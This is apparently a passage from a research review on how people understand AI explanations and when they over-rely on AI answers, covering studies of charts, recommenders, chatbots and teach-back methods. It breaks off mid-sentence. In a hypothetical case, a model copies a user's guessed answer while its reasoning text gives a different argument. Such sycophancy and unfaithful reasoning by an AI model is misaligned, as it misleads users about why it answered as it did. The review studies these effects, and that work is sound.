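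People best understood a map showing how the prediction changes with two measurements (85% correct on what it showed) and a chart ranking the measurements by importance (68%). They were also more likely to read too much into these two explanations than into a description of what would have to change for the patient to get a different prediction. Only 53% correctly understood what that description stated, but 39% recognized what it left out, the best result among the four explanations. Each explanation had only one question of this type, so some of the differences may come from the questions themselves.

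Participants who did better at understanding what the explanations stated were not significantly better at recognizing what the explanations left out. A teach-back that covers only what an explanation states would therefore miss misunderstandings about what it omits. Higher confidence did not indicate better understanding either, since people who read too much into the importance chart were more confident than those who recognized its limits.

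In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated how people make this mistake and whether it can be undone. They first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed, such as how often they paid on time. All nine used the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the current score, which the curves don't show. One reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important fact. When the researchers added explanations that did show which facts mattered most, people often stuck with their first interpretation and treated any agreement with it as confirmation.

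The researchers then ran an experiment with 316 people. Each saw either the curves or a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the applicant's score. A third got only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why. The rest had a chatbot that did the same but also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

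| Help before the test | Recognized the limits of the chart | Recognized the limits of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot pointed out what the explanation couldn't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with the full chatbot also did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer. They should have done worse on these if hearing "this explanation can't show that" many times had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain may come from practice. Even with the most help, people missed more than a third of the limits.

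These explanations were charts of a credit model, so the percentages may not apply to reasoning text. Readers may find it even easier to read too much into reasoning text, because it is written in the first person, like someone thinking aloud. It doesn't show which sentences affected the answer or whether a hint in the prompt decided it, and readers may fill those gaps by assuming what would be true of a person.

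### Teaching back reasoning that the model did not use

Suppose a user asks about the disease test from the worked example and mentions that they think the answer is 90%. The model agrees because of the user's guess, but its reasoning text gives the familiar bad argument from the test's 90% detection rate. A user who can explain this reasoning perfectly in their own words will conclude that the model confuses two kinds of probability. They may then misjudge its reliability, distrusting it on medical statistics and trusting it elsewhere, when the actual danger is that it adopts whatever guess they include in a question.

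The teach-back might still expose the error. The argument for 90% is bad whether or not the model used it, and a user who tries to explain why it works may realize that it doesn't. Their objection would be sound even though their account of the model was wrong. If the user had instead guessed 9% and the model had copied that, the text might still count the ill and healthy people correctly. Teaching it back would give the user good grounds for accepting the answer, but no evidence that the model could have found it on its own.

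Silent corrections can mislead users in a different way, by making a correct answer look wrong. A user who explains the triangle solution will notice that one side is 16 in one sentence and 13 in another. The text does contain an error, but the model added up the sides correctly, so a user who rejects the total because of the error is under-relying on the model. To find out whether the total is right, they have to work out the length themselves. The user with the disease test can more easily check where the 90% came from by asking the question again in a new conversation without the guess.

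## Whether accurate mental models lead to better correction

A user who suspects that the AI copied the 90% from their guess, and so asks the disease question again without it, is acting on a mental model of the AI. The idea that such knowledge leads to better corrections is older than today's language models, and several experiments have tested it by looking at both what people knew about a system and what they did about its mistakes.

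In some of these experiments, people correct the system by changing it so that it makes fewer mistakes in future. In others, they override a single output and leave the system as it was. Knowing how a system works should help more with changing it, because people have to predict what each change will do, whereas to override a price or a diagnosis they mainly need to know that this particular one is wrong. This fits the 1984 device experiment, in which knowing the mechanism helped people infer which buttons to press.

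### Teaching people how a recommender works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio service that chose songs for them. Listeners could rate a song, say what was wrong with it (such as "too mellow"), or tell the station to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty people, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how the recommender worked, including where it got its descriptions of artists and how it used them to decide which artists were similar. Participants then used the service on their own over five days.

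To measure process understanding, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. They scored each answer 1 if right and −1 if wrong, then multiplied it by the participant's confidence rating from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to 24. People who had the extra lesson scored higher, both immediately afterwards and five days later. The others did not catch up by using the service, although they became more confident that they understood it (from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7).

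The lesson did not clearly lead to better radio stations. Only the listener can judge whether a station suits them, so the researchers asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, and people's final understanding did not predict it either. People whose understanding improved more over the five days were more likely to say the effort was worth it, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers.

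Kulesza and colleagues see this as evidence that a better mental model helps people adjust a system. But making many adjustments may also improve people's mental models, because they can learn from the results. The researchers reply that the number of adjustments correlated with improved understanding only among people who took the extra lesson (0.39, against 0.01 for the rest). In groups of about 30, though, two correlations can easily differ that much by chance (p is about 0.13 on the standard test). The randomized comparison is more reliable. It shows that the lesson taught people how the recommender worked, but it doesn't show that the lesson made them happier with the music.

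The lesson may have made people more willing to object. Of the 30 people who took it, 22 ended the study more confident about using computers, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't take it.

### Letting people edit the reasons

Members of the same group later ran an experiment in which the corrections had a right answer. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, describe explanatory debugging, in which software shows its reasons for a prediction and the user corrects it by changing those reasons. Their program, EluciDebug, looked like an email inbox and sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It judged each message by the size of the folders and the words in the message:

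P(folder | message) ∝ P(folder) × P(first word | folder) × P(second word | folder) × ...

The program estimated the chance of each word from the messages already in the folder:

P(word | folder) = (p + occurrences of the word) / (the sum of p + occurrences over all words)

Here *p* is a small number, usually 1, that stops a word the program has never seen in a folder from reducing the whole product to zero. EluciDebug let users raise *p* for a particular word by dragging a bar. Suppose the program tracks ten words, which occur 100 times in the hockey messages, and three of those occurrences are "stanley", as in the Stanley Cup. The estimated chance of "stanley" is (1 + 3) / (10 + 100), or 3.6%. If a user raises its *p* to 11, the chance becomes (11 + 3) / (20 + 100), or 11.7%, and "stanley" becomes a much stronger sign of hockey. One such change can correct how the program sorts many future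 messages, but the user has to know that the program works by counting words.

The program started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. For 30 minutes, 40 people tried to improve it using the explanations and editable words, while 37 others could only train it by sorting messages by hand.

| Average | Explanations and editable words | Sorting by hand only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
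| Messages sorted by hand | 47 | 182 |
| Final accuracy (F1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final accuracy if the program used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

F1 scores a program's accuracy from 0 to 1, accounting for both the messages it wrongly puts in a folder and those it misses. People with the explanations ended up with higher-scoring programs after far fewer actions.

Their advantage may have come more from the tools than from understanding the program. On average they added about 34 words and removed eight, so their programs used about 36 words, while the other group's always used ten. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the sorted messages, the people who had only sorted by hand did better, because they had sorted almost four times as many messages. To sort a message, a person has to recognize that it is about hockey, for example, but doesn't need to know how the program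 works.

The gap in understanding is also hard to interpret. The test asked people how the program would sort 12 short messages and why. People in the explanation group had a chart of the program's important words in front of them, so they may have scored higher partly because they could read answers off it. Folder size also affected the program's predictions, but the groups did not differ significantly on questions about it, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

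Across all 77 people, understanding correlated modestly (0.28) with the accuracy of the finished program. The group with the editable words scored higher on both measures, so the tools could account for much of the correlation.

### Learning when a system is wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied reliability understanding without the other two kinds. Online workers watched objects go by on an assembly line while an AI system called Marvin labeled each one as defective or not. They could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button that worked out the right answer. The rule for defects was random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could only learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever the object was a small circle.

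Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. If *q* is the chance that Marvin is wrong, the average value of accepting, in cents, is

4 × (1 − q) − 16 × q = 4 − 20q

so it pays to accept only when that chance is below 20%.

Workers gradually learned simple patterns of error. One worker noticed that Marvin got small red circles wrong, then that it also got small blue ones wrong, and finally worked out that color didn't matter. That worker made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before figuring this out. Workers scored lower when the errors followed two patterns instead of one, and scores generally fell as the objects had more features.

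Workers hardly improved when Marvin was wrong 85% of the time within the pattern and 15% of the time outside it. About half still chose the worse option. But accepting a recommendation outside the pattern was worth only 1 cent on average in this version (4 − 20 × 0.15), compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. Workers who pressed the button too often therefore lost very little and had little reason to learn. This makes the result less discouraging for users of language models, whose mistakes seldom follow a clean rule.

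The researchers varied how easy Marvin's errors were to learn, and inferred workers' mental models from what they accepted and overrode. They didn't test understanding separately, so the experiment can't show whether workers who could describe the error pattern made better use of it. They also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which may have removed some honest workers who never found the pattern.

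Learning and correcting were both unusually easy in this game. Workers found out after every decision whether they had been right, and pressing the button made the correction for them. Someone who asks an AI model about tax law may not discover a mistake for months. Bansal and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that an update can make a system more accurate but worsen people's results with it, if the new version fails where they had learned to trust the old one.

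Developers could spare users some of this trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well a system does on particular groups of cases, so that users know when to override it.

### Predicting a model better and correcting it less

The best evidence against a simple link between understanding and correction comes from four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked participants to estimate apartment prices using a statistical model. Some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. All groups saw the same predictions for nearly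 every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the apartment's price themselves. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, so they had the best process understanding. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. Participants as a whole would have done better on these apartments by copying the model.

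The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because its formula ignored the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who had seen a formula stayed *closer* to this price than those who hadn't. The later experiments tested how far this result held:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people correct the three-bathroom price less if they saw the formula? |
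|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the strange layout. They also consider anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess at the model's prediction while they decided on a price. Those who knew the formula had guessed accurately, so the number they saw was too high. Those who didn't know it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and their guesses were lower than its actual prediction. This wrong mental model may have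 helped them correct the system's mistake.

Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and people who saw the formula still corrected the price less. Distraction isn't entirely convincing either, since the formula in that experiment had only two facts to take in. Koehler's theory that explaining a claim makes people believe it more may also apply. Someone who can see that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 has a reason for the high price and may stop looking for reasons against it. The warning would help under either explanation, so we can't distinguish between them from these experiments.

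The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price, and the researchers had to assume that lower estimates were better. That seems reasonable given the flaw in the formula. They also compared groups, so the results don't show that the individuals who predicted the model best corrected it least.

The formula did help the researchers find the model's mistakes. They noticed how much it added for each bathroom and chose the unusual apartments to exploit this. They were looking for a weakness, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment. People who understand how a model works may therefore be able to say where it will fail if someone asks them, but not think of this when they handle a particular case. If so, a teach-back about how a model works should also include a question about when it would go wrong.

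### Learning from an AI and learning about it

People can also learn about apartments from a formula. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025), 288 people predicted housing prices with different kinds of model. The paper distinguishes learning *from* an AI, which improves the predictions people make on their own, from learning *about* it, which improves how much weight they give its advice. Learning from an AI is a gain in content understanding, and learning about it is close to reliability understanding.

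People learned more from transparent models, especially simple ones. But they learned to weigh the advice better when the model was a black box or had a more complex formula, because they were less inclined to dismiss good advice. People who were already good at predicting prices did best with a black box, while those who were worse did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, which gave them some of both benefits.

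The better predictors' main problem was that they relied on the model too little, so correcting it less helped them. Correcting less helps only while the model's advice is usually better than the user's own judgment, and the result doesn't show that these users could have spotted a serious mistake. It also partly conflicts with the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people did not differ significantly in how far they moved toward the advice of a simple transparent model and a complex black-box one. People in the two experiments used different models and had different amounts of practice, and either difference could explain the conflict.

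### Questioning a language model

The systems in these experiments gave people a prediction to accept or reject, but a language model can also answer questions about its answer. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The answers came from *ChatBench*, a public dataset of people's work with and without AI. Participants first answered three questions alone, then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model.

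| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers by the AI alone (people alone: 55.5%) | 71% | 39% |
| Questions on which working with the AI turned a wrong answer into a right one | 29% | 25% |
| Questions on which working with the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one | 8.6% | 12.3% |

The last two rows are estimates from a statistical model. People did better with an AI even on questions that it could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an older dataset in which 1,621 people got an AI's advice and explanations but could not talk to it. On every question where that AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. Being able to question the AI may explain the difference, although the tasks and AI systems also differed.

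Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends. Here it meant thinking about what the AI knew and could do, and writing to it accordingly. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, and the researchers report no such link when people worked alone. But people who are good at this may well have some advantage on their own too. In the units of the statistical model, the estimated link for working alone was 0.40, with a plausible range of −0.16 to 0.99, and working with AI added 0.65, with a range of 0.02 to 1.26.

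The ratings come closest to measuring reliability understanding, but they capture whether people think about the AI's abilities, not whether they are right about them. A user who writes "you're bad at long sums, so do this in steps" is thinking about the AI's abilities even if the AI is excellent at long sums. The study is also correlational. A clear, detailed message could earn a high rating and get a better answer even if its writer had no insight into what the AI knows. To reduce this problem, the researchers rated each person using their messages about other questions, and controlled for features such as message length and spelling.

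They measured success by the final answer, which combines getting a good answer out of the AI with rejecting a bad one. In most of the cases where people using GPT-4o went from right to wrong, the AI's advice was correct, so better advice alone would not have prevented them.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses measures that come closer to separating these abilities. Participants judge whether an AI's solution to a math word problem is correct and, if they think it is wrong, write feedback to help the AI fix it. The researchers record how often people judge correctly and what share of the wrong solutions the AI corrects after their feedback. The second figure alone can't show whether people miss wrong solutions or give feedback that doesn't fix them. It would be 30% if they noticed 60% of the wrong solutions and their feedback fixed half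 of those, or if they noticed 30% and their feedback fixed them all. However, the study pairs these measures with ratings of trust, usefulness and ease of use, not with a test of comprehension.

Experiments with language models that measure both comprehension and correction have had mixed results. In the AI writing assistant experiment, the longer video improved people's process understanding, but their letters contained more errors. Among the students who built tic-tac-toe games, those who understood their code better were better at extending it, although extending a program is a different task from catching a mistake in it.

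None of these experiments randomly gave some people a better understanding of an answer's content and then measured how often they caught errors in it. Researchers could run a simple version with the disease test. They could use a different disease to teach half the participants how to count the ill and healthy people who test positive, and give the other half an equally long lesson on how language models work. Everyone would then get a mix of right and wrong answers from an AI, without knowing how many were wrong. Researchers would count both the wrong answers people corrected and the right ones they rejected, to see whether understanding had made them better judges or only more suspicious.

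## Accepting wrong answers without understanding them

In several recent experiments, researchers had an AI give wrong answers and recorded how often people accepted them. The results are some of the clearest evidence that people over-rely on language models. But the experiments mostly did not test what people understood, so they give little evidence that people accepted wrong answers because they didn't understand them, and other explanations are plausible.

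### When "I don't know" is an option

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know, and some could also ask an AI. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered nearly all the questions wrong.

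In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who had it. The AI failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the gap grew to 44% against 3%. In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

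| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people who had the AI were right about a third as often as those who didn't (9.2% against 27.5% across the three experiments). If they had only replaced "I don't know" with the AI's wrong answers, the two groups would have been right equally often, so some of them must have given up right answers, or guesses that would have been right, in favor of the AI's.

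The drop in accuracy may be somewhat exaggerated, because the marking favored vague answers. One question asked what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a Toyota, but the researchers also accepted "a car". The model answered that she drives a Fiat 500, so someone who copied it presumably got no credit, while someone who guessed "a car" was marked correct. The marking doesn't affect the number of people who declined to answer.

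Payment made people with access to the AI ask it slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the third experiment) and answer more accurately. In the last two experiments, payment also made them more willing to decline, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI.

Given how confident they were, answering made sense. The third experiment asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. With payment, it was 37.7 and 73.5. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, it pays to answer if the chance of being right is above 50%. If we treat the confidence ratings as probabilities, paid participants with the AI could expect to earn 4.7 cents per question:

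10 × 0.735 − 10 × 0.265 = 4.7

People with the AI got 17% of the questions right and about 81% wrong, so they lost about 6.4 cents per question. Those without it lost about 1.3 cents. The main mistake of those with the AI was thinking its answers were probably right.

### Following a wrong answer to a puzzle

People either remember a film detail or don't, but they can work out the puzzles used in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Shaw and Nave propose that people who use AI sometimes fall into "cognitive surrender", adopting its answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool to help with their own reasoning.

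In their three experiments, a total of 1,372 people each answered seven questions from versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

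In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on about half the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77 versus 65 out of 100), and getting more wrong answers from it did not significantly reduce their confidence.

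The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, which was 14.3 points across all questions. People consulted it on only 52.8% of those questions, so if it affected only the people who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528), which is still a large effect.

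Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the first outcome as surrender and the second as offloading, but these outcomes don't show how much anyone thought. Someone who carefully checked the chatbot's reasoning and made the same mistake would still be counted as surrendering.

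In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither money nor feedback. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the money and how much from the feedback.

People were more likely to resist the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI less, enjoyed effortful thinking, or scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Trust predicted who followed the chatbot in both of the first two experiments, while intelligence did so only in the first.

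### Explanations, sources and evidence

The chatbot in those experiments always explained its answers. To test the effect of explanations, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions and an AI's answer to each. Participants did not know that half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

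| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. So some of this agreement, as with the puzzles, came from people's own mistakes.

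Explanations made people more likely to agree with wrong answers, but they increased agreement with right answers even more. So people who saw an explanation and no sources were slightly more accurate overall, though the researchers did not test this difference. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

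Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate.

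Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people understood the reasons for an answer. Someone trying to explain in their own words why the population figures support the answer would have had to compare the figures, and would probably have noticed that they don't support it. Many participants apparently didn't compare the figures, or compared them and believed the AI anyway. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so those questions may have differed from the others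 in other ways.

But a user can also follow an argument perfectly and miss a false premise. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, an error that explaining the doubling would not have revealed. One participant accepted the answer at first and discovered the error only after checking sources.

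In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made sources much easier to check. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and two documents that people could open on the same screen. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

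People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The group without explanations was the most likely to open both every time (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so reading the documents may have made up for the lack of an explanation.

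The 35.7% is much lower than the 70 to 80% in the other experiments, but participants here could choose more research without penalty, and they did so for about a quarter of the right verdicts too. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helps people judge an AI's output. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without access to the documents. The later version of the study in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that people followed the AI less often when they reported using the evidence, but they may have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the verdict.

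As in the puzzle experiments, people who trusted the AI more followed it more (a correlation of 0.43). They also used the evidence less (−0.29). The paper reports negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation. Those figures average −0.29, so they are probably the correlations between trust and using the evidence.

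### Why people accept wrong answers

A lack of understanding is only one possible cause of over-reliance. People may sensibly trust a tool that is usually right, save themselves effort, respond to a confident tone, or wrongly believe that the AI is good at a particular kind of question. These causes predict different remedies:

| Possible cause | What should make people accept fewer wrong answers |
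|---|---|
| They don't understand the subject | Teaching them the subject |
| They sensibly trust a tool that is usually right | Finding out that it is often wrong here |
| They save effort | Higher stakes or easier checking |
| The answer sounds confident | The same answer in more hesitant words |
| They overrate the AI on this kind of question | Accurate information about where it fails |

Failing to understand the answers can't explain the film results. If an AI says that a team wears blue, anyone can restate the answer, and there is no reasoning to follow. To spot a wrong answer, participants needed to remember the film or know that the model was bad at such questions. For the puzzles, the link with fluid intelligence suggests that being able to work out the answer helps people reject wrong ones. But more intelligent people may also be more willing to disagree with a chatbot.

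Ignorance doesn't explain all of the mistakes either. In the last two film experiments, payment made people with the AI more accurate, recovering about a third of the accuracy they had lost by having it. Payment did not improve the accuracy of people without the AI, so it did not help them remember more about films. Some people with the AI evidently could have come up with a right answer themselves, and they gave it up less easily once mistakes cost money.

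This fits the idea that people accept answers to save effort, as the cost-benefit account of checking would predict. The two studies of sources fit it too, since people opened documents that were on the screen far more often than they followed links, although the tasks also differed. But saving effort doesn't explain well why people asked about the films at all. Asking the AI and typing in its answer takes more work than leaving a question blank, yet people without payment asked about more than five out of six questions.

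Shaw and Nave ran an experiment with a 30-second time limit, which makes it harder to think for oneself. People under time pressure followed wrong answers about as often as others (72.3% against 74.6%). But they also followed right answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Beliefs about reliability explain more of the results. People who trusted AI more followed it more in both the puzzle and fact-checking experiments, and the film participants were confident enough in it to justify answering. Whether their trust was sensible is less clear. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the film questions correctly, though all three got Monica's car wrong. Someone used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer, and participants never learned that they were using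 a weaker one. They may therefore have judged AI in general fairly well but overestimated the model they were using. Shaw and Nave likewise say that surrender is not inherently irrational.

Feedback on the puzzles gave people a chance to discover that the chatbot was often wrong. They followed its wrong answers much less often and its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Distrust alone would have made them reject more right answers too, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because they checked more.

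A general warning may not be enough to correct people's beliefs. According to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), about two thirds of participants in simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though they knew its advice could be wrong. The advice was random. Inflated beliefs about AI don't always lead to over-reliance. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people who attributed emotions to an AI were slightly less likely to take its advice.

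The effect of a confident tone is the least tested. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that when a model seems to have human abilities, deferring to it becomes plausible, sometimes for the wrong reasons. The argument is conceptual, and none of the experiments here gave people the same answer in both a confident and a hesitant tone. Kim and colleagues' explanations made wrong answers sound more authoritative, but people already accepted 78% of the wrong answers that came without explanations. In the fact-checking experiment, people used the AI's verdict 46.5% of the time when its certainty score was low and 62.6% when it was high. This suggests that people respond to stated doubt, but the low and high scores were for different claims.

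Mistaken beliefs about reliability are therefore the best-supported explanation for why people accept wrong answers, and saving effort probably contributes. Poor understanding of an answer's content may also matter, particularly for puzzles, but these experiments can't show how much.

### A test of whether understanding makes the difference

In the disease-test experiment suggested earlier, a lesson in counting might help people partly by making them more careful in general. To separate this effect from better understanding, researchers could randomly assign each person a lesson in one of two subjects, then have everyone judge an AI's answers on both.

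Suppose each person learns about either disease tests or compound interest, then accepts answers on both subjects, rejects them or says they don't know. If understanding helps, people should accept fewer wrong answers on the subject they learned than on the other, and no fewer right ones. For example, they might accept 50% of wrong answers on the subject they learned and 80% on the other, but 90% of right answers on both. If the lesson only makes people suspicious, they should accept fewer answers, right and wrong, on both subjects. Comparing each person's results across the two subjects also rules out differences in intelligence or general trust in AI as explanations.

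Someone who has just had a lesson on disease tests may feel like an expert and object to the AI's answers more freely, whether or not they learned anything. A second group could therefore get an equally long lesson on the history of each subject, which would make it familiar without teaching anyone to solve the problems. To measure comprehension, researchers could ask everyone to explain a problem and solve it again with different numbers. These questions might make people think harder, so half the participants should get them only after judging the AI's answers.

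The same experiment could test the other possible causes. Researchers could pay a random half of the participants for accuracy and randomly vary how confident the AI sounds. They could also ask participants beforehand how many of the AI's answers on each subject they expect to be right, and tell some of them the true figure. If understanding matters in its own right, the lesson should still help among people who have the same incentives, get answers in the same tone and know how often the AI is wrong.

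Some of the wrong answers should contain sound reasoning from a false disease rate. A lesson in counting gives people no way to notice that the rate is false. If people who took the lesson also reject these answers more often than people who didn't, the lesson must have changed something besides their understanding.

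## Trials that make users explain before they accept

In the experiments on wrong answers, people could accept what the AI told them without much thought. An explanation gate prevents this by making them explain the answer first. Few researchers have tested one, but several have tried related measures, such as having people decide before they see the AI's answer or turning its explanations into questions.

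### A precedent from surgery

*The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 34 volunteers played patients with gallstones and student doctors played the surgeon. All the volunteers heard the same script about the risks and benefits of gallbladder removal. The surgeon then just invited questions from half of them, chosen at random. The other half had to state the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words. The surgeon corrected them, asked them to say it all again, and cleared up anything still wrong.

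On ten true-or-false questions, the teach-back group averaged 8.35 right answers and the others 7.38 (p = 0.048). Only five people knew that diarrhea or similar changes are common after the operation, and all five had done the teach-back. The teach-back group's consultations took just under nine minutes, nearly two and a half minutes longer than the others'.

The improvement may have come from hearing more rather than from explaining, because the surgeon went over the key points again with the teach-back group between the two attempts. A third group that heard the key points twice and explained nothing would have separated the two effects. The trial also can't show whether better understanding changes what patients decide, because the researchers told every volunteer to agree to the operation.

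People in the teach-back group trusted the surgeon more (3.92 against 3.51 on a four-point scale), which is good if the surgeon is right. In the puzzle and fact-checking experiments, people who trusted AI more also followed it more, so if teaching back an AI model's answers made people trust the model more, they might accept more of its mistakes.

### How the VibeCheck gate works

Sankaranarayanan tested the explanation gate VibeCheck on 78 novice programmers, who were students or had recently finished a coding bootcamp. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the web framework they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a website where students log in, browse courses and enroll in ones that don't clash. A third of them, chosen at random, worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used it with the gate, which worked like this:

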